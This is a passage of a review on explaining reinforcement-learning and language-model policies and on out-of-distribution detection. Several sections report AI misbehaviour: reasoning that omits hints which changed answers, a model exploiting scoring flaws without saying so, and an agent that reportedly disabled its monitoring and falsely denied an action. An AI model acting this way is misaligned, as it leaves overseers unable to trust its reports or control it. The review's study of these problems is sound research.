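What a prediction study measures also depends on which answers count as correct. Qian and colleagues show participants a surrogate policy and ask them to work out the agent's action from it. If the researchers mark the answers against the surrogate, they learn whether people can read it. To learn whether it helps people predict the original network, they have to mark the answers against the network's own actions.

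Asking people to find the cause of an agent's mistakes comes closer to testing whether an explanation is accurate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study in which 70 people, about half of them with explanations, did this for an agent in a version of the game Crafter. Success would be stronger evidence of accuracy than a good rating, provided that the researchers had confirmed the cause by experiment and were not just comparing participants' guesses with their own.

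An accurate explanation can weaken people's bond with an agent they work with. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) paired 38 people with an agent in a cooking game. One part of the agent's network picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The explanations stated the chosen subtask, in text or aloud, so they reported a choice that directed the agent's actions. Teams with explanations scored 114 points on average and teams without them scored 125, a difference small enough to be chance. People who got spoken explanations rated their bond with the agent 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those who got none.

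Fernandes and Sardinha think the bond was weaker because the agent kept switching subtasks. It chooses a subtask again at every step, so it often abandoned the one it had just announced. One participant complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". The announcements were accurate about the agent's current choice, but "I'm going to" also implies a commitment to future steps, which the policy doesn't include. The audio group had only ten people, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

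### Telling accurate explanations from convincing ones

The two agents on the lava grid show which differences each kind of test can detect.

| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "It goes right because of the lava", about the agent that detects lava | "It goes right here whatever is above it", about the agent that memorised its route |
| **Inaccurate** | "It goes right because of the lava", about the agent that memorised its route | "It goes right because it has taken an even number of steps", about either agent |

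A satisfaction survey can show which explanations are convincing, but it can't distinguish between the two convincing ones, because people are rating the same sentence. Asking about accuracy directly doesn't solve this. *CausalXRL* (2026) had participants rate whether its explanations were "consistent with the agents' strategies". People who have watched an agent for a while can judge whether an explanation fits what they saw, but the lava sentence fits what both agents do on the training grid.

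A prediction task on the training grid has the same weakness. Anyone who believes the lava sentence will predict that the agent goes right, and will be correct about both agents. If the researchers move the bridge, the same person will expect both agents to avoid the lava and will be wrong about the one that memorised its route. But people may also predict badly because they don't believe the true sentence about memorisation, so a low score doesn't show whether an explanation is inaccurate or unconvincing. A prediction task can still identify explanations that are both accurate and convincing, as long as it includes situations where a false explanation would lead to a different prediction.

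A computational test can separate accurate explanations from inaccurate ones without participants, but again only if it includes new layouts. It does not measure whether people will believe or understand the explanation. Researchers could cover all four cells with fairly little work by creating one set of altered layouts, running the policy on them, and asking people with and without the explanation to predict what the policy did.

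## Policies explained in words, including the reasoning of language models

A separate program that observes the agent can write an explanation such as "it goes right because of the lava." If the agent is a language model, it can write the explanation itself, either before moving, while working out what to do, or afterwards, when someone asks why it moved. A separate program's explanation is only a guess unless the program has some access to the policy. A language model that explains itself afterwards may have that access but not use it. Reasoning written before a move can help to cause the move, so researchers can test whether it did by changing the text and checking whether the move changes.

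### Learning to sound like a player

Some of the earliest work on generated explanations didn't aim for accuracy. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to comment on an agent playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons. From these pairs, the researchers built a grammar that generates suitable sentences for each situation, and the network learned to translate the state of the game and the agent's action into such a sentence. They acknowledge that these "rationalizations" need not reflect how the agent decides.

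Ehsan and colleagues tested accuracy by checking whether each sentence matched the grammar's rule for that situation. It did in 69 to 80% of cases, depending on the map, compared with 17 to 20% for always using the most common rule. But a perfect score would show only that the network produces what a human player would say, and they note that reinforcement-learning agents don't learn to play Frogger the way people do.

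They then showed 53 people three robots doing the same task in the same way. One gave rationalisations, one announced its next action and one displayed numerical utilities. People were most satisfied with the rationalisations and least satisfied with the numbers. One participant felt able to "get into" the rationalising robot's mind. The likely order of accuracy was roughly the reverse, since the announcements were true and the numbers were probably closest to what an agent computes.

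A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), compared a generator that saw only the part of the board the agent needed with one that saw all of it. The wider view allows richer explanations, but it also lets the generator cite a car that the agent couldn't see. The study measured how people perceived the agent with each generator, so its results don't show how often the generator made this error.

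### Language models that describe another policy

A language model can explain a policy without recordings of players, because it has learned from human writing what people would say. Zhang and colleagues found that such explanations can be very misleading. They programmed their search-and-rescue agents by hand, so they knew each agent's real strategy. One agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while another explored every room first. In some states, both strategies lead to the same action. GPT-4 explained 20 moves from such states for each agent, and an expert checked whether it had identified the right strategy.

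| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Agent that clears rubble first | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a decision tree that copies the agent | 90% | 90% |
| Samples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble to rescue people. Without any information about the agent's behaviour, it was right 70% of the time about the agent that fitted this assumption and never about the exploring agent. A test with only the first agent would have made these guesses look fairly accurate. Even with the decision tree, GPT-4 correctly named the exploring agent's specific goal in only 35% of these states.

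GPT-4 sometimes made more false statements when it had samples of behaviour than when it had none. Zhang and colleagues think it was more cautious without them.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules from written explanations of a policy so that a program can check whether the rules are correct. *From Actions to Words* (2025) asked people to rate written summaries of a policy against video summaries, including for accuracy. Extracting rules is more promising because a program can detect when a rule is wrong about the policy.

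Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained the language model that writes the explanations to fit a particular policy. In their StarCraft II experiments, the training works as follows:

1. The writer reads the preceding states, actions and rewards, but not the action that the agent took next. It writes an analysis of the agent's decision.
2. Three other language models read the analysis and estimate how plausible each possible action is.
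3. A flow-matching model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic samples, learns to produce similar estimates. It trains only on analyses that led the other models to the right action.
4. The writer earns a reward for each sentence that raises this model's estimate for the agent's actual action.

Hiding the action keeps the writer from simply restating it. GPT-4o correctly inferred the agent's action from the explanation 76.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 64.0% when the writer had trained directly on the three models' estimates, and 45.5% when the explanations came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model with no training on this task. Blanking out the action wherever an explanation named it lowered the 76.4% to 74.3%. Yang and colleagues also tested explanations on people, but reported results only for mathematics problems.

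Nearly a quarter of the StarCraft explanations therefore led GPT-4o to the wrong action, and the others aren't necessarily accurate. For example, an agent might attack an enemy because it is the nearest, while the writer explains that it is the weakest. If the enemy is both, GPT-4o will still infer the right action and the writer will earn its reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the flow-matching model's rewards stay close to human judgements of the explanations, given certain assumptions about the errors in the other models' estimates. This doesn't guarantee that the explanations match how the policy works.

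### Testing each claim on the policy

A stricter test checks an explanation in situations other than the one it describes. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three policies for the game Crafter. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. One language model explains a policy's behaviour, and a second turns the explanation into five predictions of the form "if the state changed in this way, the agent would do that". A program then makes each change and runs the policy. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions.

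| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools such as SHAP, following a fixed procedure | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with tests of individual claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The successful method splits a draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones, using up to three calls to tools that query the policy. For example, a draft might claim that the agent is making a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The program removes the iron from the state and runs the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the language model has to delete or rewrite the claim. Simply asking the language model to review its draft brought almost no improvement, so the method's success doesn't come from rewriting alone.

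More than half of the predictions from the verified explanations were wrong, and even the score of 0.46 may overstate how well the method works. Both the method and the benchmark test explanations by editing states, so a verified explanation is likely to keep claims that such edits can confirm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. They also didn't test a competing method with the same number of extra queries that weren't aimed at specific claims.

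Kim and colleagues also show how a badly chosen benchmark can hide the problem. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74, the best result of any method (guessing would score 0.5). The classifiers mostly behaved as common sense would suggest. When the team retrained the reoffending classifier without its most important feature, the number of prior crimes, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. A benchmark for explanations therefore needs policies that sometimes behave unexpectedly, like Zhang and colleagues' agent that ignored rubble until it had explored every room.

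When the policy is a language model working through a long task, even describing what it did can be difficult. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a program condenses the record of a run into a structured report, and a language model writes a narrative from that report. The study measures separately whether the narrative matches the report and whether it matches the original run, relying on people to judge the match to the run. A narrative can pass both tests and still give the wrong reason for what the policy did.

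### Asking a language model why it chose

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, and these models can describe their own choices. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help an observer predict the model's other answers. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a second patient who differs from the first in at most two features. It predicts what the first model will answer for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and five different observers. Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

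NSG = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without)

where *A* is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5%, which correspond to rises in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But about 5 to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading": all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

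In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so its first answer didn't come from a consistent rule against taking action.

A gain of 100% isn't always possible, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so this inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

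The most informative experiment replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The substitute explanations achieved gains of 28.0 to 33.2%, compared with 30.2 to 35.9% for the models' own. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But the substitutes, which were based only on the question and the answer, still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would tend to give.

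The results also cover only single yes-or-no decisions under ordinary conditions. A long series of actions may be harder to explain, and Mayne and colleagues don't know whether the findings would hold for a model with an incentive to mislead. The average gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.

### Training on the faithfulness score

If researchers can score self-explanations automatically, they can also reward a model for high scores. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

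In one test of whether explanations are faithful, a model answers a question, then answers it again with a word or phrase inserted. For example, asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer instead that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. The model scores 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

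Across a whole dataset, the researchers measure the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether it appears in the explanation. For randomly inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. They report up to 0.664 when the insertion was a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, and up to 0.691 on datasets that the models hadn't trained on. Those last two figures need checking, because the paper gives the same ones for a different test, in which the models were only asked whether an insertion had changed their answer.

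Some of the improvement may be an artefact of the labels. Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to determine which insertions mattered, and didn't update these labels as training changed the model. They warn that the model's answers may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The models also learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Short explanations are a safe way to avoid penalties, but they can leave out other reasons that a reader needs.

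The models' success on new datasets suggests that they learned more than a list of answers. But the skill barely transferred from one kind of insertion to another. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.178 on hints, while Qwen did not improve. Neither model improved on random words after training on hints. The training probably taught the models, at least in part, to report one kind of influence, and there is little evidence that it made their explanations more accurate in general. Running Mayne and colleagues' prediction test before and after training would be a good independent check, as long as the training didn't include that test.

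### Reasoning before acting

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a related experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, but rarely mentioned those flaws in its reasoning.

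These experiments are convincing evidence that written reasoning can leave out an important cause. Mayne and colleagues point out that the experiments became less useful as models improved, because a model that ignores the hint provides no case to examine. They also note that Anthropic admitted, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

Another approach is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the decision changes. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how easily this can mislead. It studies a version of Qwen3-8B that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Without written reasoning, the model decided to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken.

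The content of the written reasoning had only a modest influence on the policy's decisions. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, which has the form of reasoning without the content, like a placebo explanation, changed even more. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back towards interrupting all the time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring decisions closer to the originals than filler did.

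Mendi and Bent also trained probes to predict the decision from the network's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.631 achieved using the text of the conversation. After the reasoning, they scored 0.976, so the decision seems to form while the model writes. But a probe at the end might only be detecting the conclusion the model has just written, so this result can't show which of the stated reasons mattered.

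Mendi and Bent then tried to make the model depend more on its reasoning. A correct decision earned 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. The training did not increase even the dependence it rewarded. They suggest that the reward mostly measured sensitivity to the format. They also found that changing the random seed affected the results more than changing the reward did, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence that the reward worked.

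The most accurate version of the policy writes no reasoning. It scored 0.620 on a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, while the original model with reasoning scored 0.536. A developer who wants reasons to inspect may therefore have to accept less accurate decisions.

### Whether the action must pass through the stated reasons

Vision-language-action models turn camera images into movements for a robot or vehicle, and some write out their reasoning first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drive a car. The planner in the study writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping", then produces a path for the car.

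They distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the written steps to be consistent with the scene, with each other and with the path. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the written steps to cause the path:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

Under this definition, information can affect the car's action only through the text. If a researcher changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if staying in the lane would fit the camera images better.

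A consistent explanation can fail this test because the network might choose its path directly from the images and separately write a sensible justification, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. They also offer a proof that mechanistic faithfulness guarantees consistency, but it assumes that when one step causes the next, the two also make sense together. This assumption fails if the model writes that a green light is red and brakes because of what it wrote. The text is inconsistent with the scene, but it correctly explains the braking. GPT-5-mini's misjudgement of its position on the lava grid may be a case of this kind.

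Requiring every influence to pass through the text is probably too strict for most purposes. A short justification can't contain every detail of lane position and speed that a car needs to steer. An explanation can still be accurate if the stated reasons are among the main causes of the manoeuvre and the images supply only the details. To establish that, researchers would have to edit the reasons and measure how much the path changes. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical as a training target, so they train for consistency instead.

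They first compared the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the car's path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies, and used its judgements as a reward for their own planner. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, which was not in the training data.

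| Training of the planner | Fully consistent explanations | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 27.7% | 6.117 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.169 |
| Rewards for an accurate path and for consistency | 61.4% | 4.324 |

Consistency improved a lot and the path got only slightly worse, but nearly four in ten explanations still contained an inconsistency. The improvement may also be partly specific to the judge, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and judged the final explanations. Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87 to 95% of cases, but training can exploit its remaining errors.

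In a further experiment that comes closer to testing causes, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, then checked whether the planner's written reasoning and path responded. For the planner trained on consistency, the path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and the reasoning in 18.2%. Both responded and agreed with each other in only 7.6%, so in most of the scenes where the car reacted, the text didn't correctly explain why. This suggests that information about the hazard can reach the path without passing through the written reasoning, although some of the reactions may have been coincidences.

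Foutter and colleagues report that their planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the combined measure. With so few scenes, that means about five successes against three, which is far too small a difference to show that training for consistency makes a car safer. The text does need checking, though, because in one example a planner trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

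### False accounts in deployed systems

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The case shows that an agent can be wrong about what it did as well as why, and that false accounts also occur in ordinary use, outside laboratory tests that might cause them by planting a hint or asking prepared questions, as such tests usually do. It doesn't show how often this happens, because a company can report only the cases it notices. A false denial is also easier to notice than a false reason, because the company can check the denial against a log, which usually contains no independent record of the agent's reasons.

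Researchers can translate a model's internal activity into text instead of relying on the model's own account. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this is proving tractable and that the company already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

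That caution is justified, because a translation is itself an explanation in words and can be fluent but wrong. Researchers can test a translation the same way they test the labels in the maze and Sokoban networks. If the text describes a plan to turn left, they can remove the activity it supposedly translates and check whether the agent still turns left.

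## Detecting when a policy is outside what it has learned

A correct translation of an agent's plan to turn left doesn't show whether the agent has been in such a situation before. Meeting NIST's principle of knowledge limits requires detecting when an agent is outside the conditions it was designed for. The usual tool is a detector, a program that runs alongside the policy, scores how unfamiliar each step looks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

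### Why the policy's own confidence is a poor guide

Many policies output a probability for each action, and it is tempting to read a high probability as a sign that the agent knows what it is doing. The network usually computes these probabilities from a score *z* for each action:

P(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ) / Σ exp(*z*_b)

where the sum runs over all the actions *b*. Nothing in this formula depends on how often the agent has met the state. Suppose a simple network chooses between right and left using one number, *x*, and its score for right exceeds its score for left by 2*x*. In training, *x* was always between 0 and 1, so the probability of going right never rose above 88%. If *x* is suddenly 10, the probability is 99.9999998%. The network is most certain where it has no experience at all. On the lava grid, a network that ignores the lava cells gives exactly the same probabilities after the bridge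 moves as before.

A low probability is no more informative, because an agent with two equally short routes may choose between them at random in a state it has visited thousands of times. Detectors therefore try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience and shrinks with more data. The other main kind, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the environment, such as a slippery floor, and more training doesn't remove it.

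Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that policies tend to behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations without indicating any uncertainty. The robot-control policies in their experiments output a single action and no probabilities, so their output could not indicate uncertainty.

### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

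One family of detectors measures disagreement. Researchers train several value networks on the same task from different random starting weights, then compute the variance of their estimates:

*u*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*M*) Σ [*Q*ₘ(*s*, *a*) − *Q̄*(*s*, *a*)]²

where *M* is the number of networks and *Q̄* their average. Training pushes all the networks towards the same value in states with plenty of data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. In the cell below the lava, five networks might value going right at 44, 43, 45, 44 and 44, a variance of 0.4. After the bridge moves, they might give 44, 12, −51, 38 and −3, a variance of about 1,163. But if all five learned to ignore the lava, they will still give about 44, and the variance will stay near zero just before a fatal step.

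A second approach is to learn a model of the environment and measure how wrong its predictions are. Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM, trains five networks to predict the next state from the present state and the action. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, from which the program draws 200 samples. The score is the error of the best of these 1,000 predictions:

score = min (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

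where *n* is the number of values that describe the state, *ŝ*ᵢ is a predicted value and *s*ᵢ the one that occurred. Taking the minimum means that one good prediction is enough to make a step count as familiar, so ordinary randomness should rarely cause an alarm. The score arrives only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was a step into lava.

Detectors can also measure the distance from the training states. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

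*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* describes the present state, *μ* is the average over the training states, and the matrix *Σ* records how the values varied together. A small deviation counts as large if the training states hardly varied in that direction. *x* can hold the raw state or the features that an inner layer of the policy network computes from it. Features are more practical for screen images, where a difference in pixels means little. However, if the network learned nothing about lava, its features may barely change when the bridge moves. The raw state would change, but it would also change with irrelevant details such as the color of the walls.

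### Why most alarms can be false

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar steps that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar steps that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar step scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

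A detector with good rates can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are unfamiliar and 95 of those raise an alarm. So do 5% of the 9,900 familiar steps, which is 495. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

An operator who gets five false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be real.

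### Changed observations and changed dynamics

Danesh and Fern (2021) built one of the early benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. They ran trained agents in seven standard environments, including LunarLander and several simulated walking robots, and changed either the sensors or the physics at a random moment in each run. The four sensor changes were added noise, a sensor stuck at zero, a miscalibrated sensor and a slow drift. The four physics changes were wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. All their detectors relied on prediction error.

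Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the environment, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed physics. The changes that were harder to detect also tended to reduce the agent's return more. In LunarLander, the average return fell from 213.5 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with changed physics. False alarms occurred on 9 to 18% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

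Haider and colleagues focused on changed dynamics. They altered a robot's mass, pushed it with an outside force, or modified its actions by scaling them, shifting them or adding noise. For severe changes in four tasks, the detector PEDM had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96. For changes of about 1%, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, which is close to chance. They find this acceptable because the small changes reduced the policy's reward by at most 1%. That is reasonable if the detector is meant to find where the policy becomes unreliable.

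When they used only the disagreement among PEDM's predictions, without comparing the predictions with what happened, the AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence. These networks predict states rather than values, so the result is only indirect evidence about ensembles of value networks. Ensembles did better in other studies. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensembles performed best of three ways to estimate uncertainty. Danesh and Fern improved the AUROC in all seven environments, by 0.03 to 0.08, when they used five prediction models instead of one. But they scored prediction error, so this doesn't show that disagreement works by itself.

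### Changes that show only over several steps

Danesh and Fern's detector was poor at catching slow drift when it predicted one step ahead, because each step looked almost normal. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made it much better at catching drift but worse at noticing a sensor that had shut down.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a harder version of this problem. They trained agents with random noise already present. At some point in each test run, the noise kept its strength but each error began to depend on an earlier one:

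*Y*ₜ = *φY*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

where *Y*ₜ is the error at step *t*, *φ* sets how much of the last error carries over, and *ε*ₜ is fresh noise. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, since it distorts every picture in the same way. No single error looks unusual, and only the sequence reveals the fault.

PEDM averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment's dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps. With noisy observations in Cart Pole, it scored 0.81 to 0.93, while PEDM scored 0.51 to 0.62. With noisy dynamics in Reacher, a robot-arm task, DEXTER scored only 0.51 to 0.70, so it still missed much of the noise it was designed to detect.

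To decide when to raise an alarm, they add up the evidence over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜ − *Ā*)

where *A*ₜ is the present score and *Ā* the average score in normal conditions. Many slightly high scores can then trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. They set the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would cause an alarm, which is much stricter than 1% of steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, DEXTER with this rule took 8 to 43 steps on average to detect the change, compared with 80 to 199 for PEDM with the same rule.

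Oddly, DEXTER also did worse on the severe version of Haider and colleagues' changes than on the minor version in nine out of ten comparisons. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its poor performance on severe changes to its need for a longer stretch of data, and they suggest combining the two detectors.

Many of DEXTER's 794 statistics may be unnecessary. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced them with two: the average over the recent steps, and the similarity of the latest observation to the ones before it. They report that this takes about 600 times less computation and improves accuracy by around five percentage points on average.

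### Detectors that mostly tell the time

Most of these studies compare the steps after a change with the steps before it in the same kind of run. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) show in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this can seriously inflate the results, because many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. A detector that only counted steps would separate "before" from "after" perfectly within a single run. The comparison can also understate a detector's performance. Some of the simpler methods that Haider and colleagues tested had an AUROC as low as 0.23 on minor changes in Cart Pole, because the opening moves of each episode were rarer than anything that came later.

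Mittag and colleagues run each episode again from the same random seed without the fault, then compare step 300 of one run with step 300 of the other. Under this test, the AUROC of a detector based on chaos theory fell from 0.90 to 0.54, while PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Under the old scoring method, the chaos-theory detector had scored 0.81 even when none of the episodes contained a fault.

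They tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander. The table lists six of these faults and the detector with the highest AUROC for each. The last column gives the result of the earlier calculation, using the false-alarm rate in the column before it and assuming that 1% of steps are unfamiliar.

| Fault | Best AUROC | False-alarm rate when 95% are detected | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
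| Noise on the sensors | 0.999 | 0.0% | Nearly all |
| All movements exaggerated | 0.927 | 17.0% | 5% |
| Engine repeats an old command | 0.919 | 50.9% | 2% |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 0.869 | 48.7% | 2% |
| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 84.6% | 1% |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 87.6% | 1% |

For the faulty engine, only about one alarm in fifty is correct, even though the AUROC is above 0.9. In the last two rows, the alarms are barely more informative than picking steps at random. Late observations are hard to detect because each one is an actual recent state of the lander and so looks plausible.

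A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the detector ever raises an alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC but took 272 steps on average to respond, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score PEDM had produced on normal data, and few later scores exceeded that threshold. In the main-engine case, it never raised an alarm.

A larger study from November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Its new detector uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one. It compares the two, adjusts for the normal score at that point in the episode, and averages the result over 20 steps. It had the highest AUROC, 0.958 compared with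 0.917 for PEDM. When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar steps, it also flagged 12.8% of familiar ones. If 1% of steps were unfamiliar, about 7% of its alarms at that setting would be correct.

The backward model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model did about as well or better, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. More importantly, the main comparison includes only the four faults whose strength they could control in all six environments. This excludes late observations and main-engine faults, the two hardest types in LunarLander, so the higher scores are not evidence that detectors have become better at finding the changes they used to miss.

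### Stopping before something breaks

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough and a person or another program can respond sensibly. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In normal conditions, the arm succeeded 99 times out of 100. They then changed the box in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

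To find out how early an alarm had to come, they replayed each dangerous episode and froze the arm one step earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. The table gives the results for PEDM, with the threshold set so that 99% of normal scores stayed below it.

| Change | AUROC | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Dangers caught in time | False-alarm rate |
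|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that keeps moving | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

All three detectors in the study had an average AUROC of about 0.9, yet they detected only 52 to 65% of the dangers in time, with false-alarm rates of 81 to 85%. For the moving box, freezing the arm would have prevented fewer than half of the accidents, which limited how much better detection could have helped.

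In most of the false alarms, the detectors were right that the situation was new. The sphere, for example, was new to the robot, but the robot still delivered it successfully in 56 of 100 episodes. The detectors measured whether a situation was unfamiliar, while the operator needs to know whether the policy will fail in it. A robot that stopped at every unfamiliar object would avoid many accidents but would be almost useless.

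Freezing is also not always safe. It works for a robot arm over a table, but a car on a motorway needs a more careful fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over.

### Asking for help and yielding control

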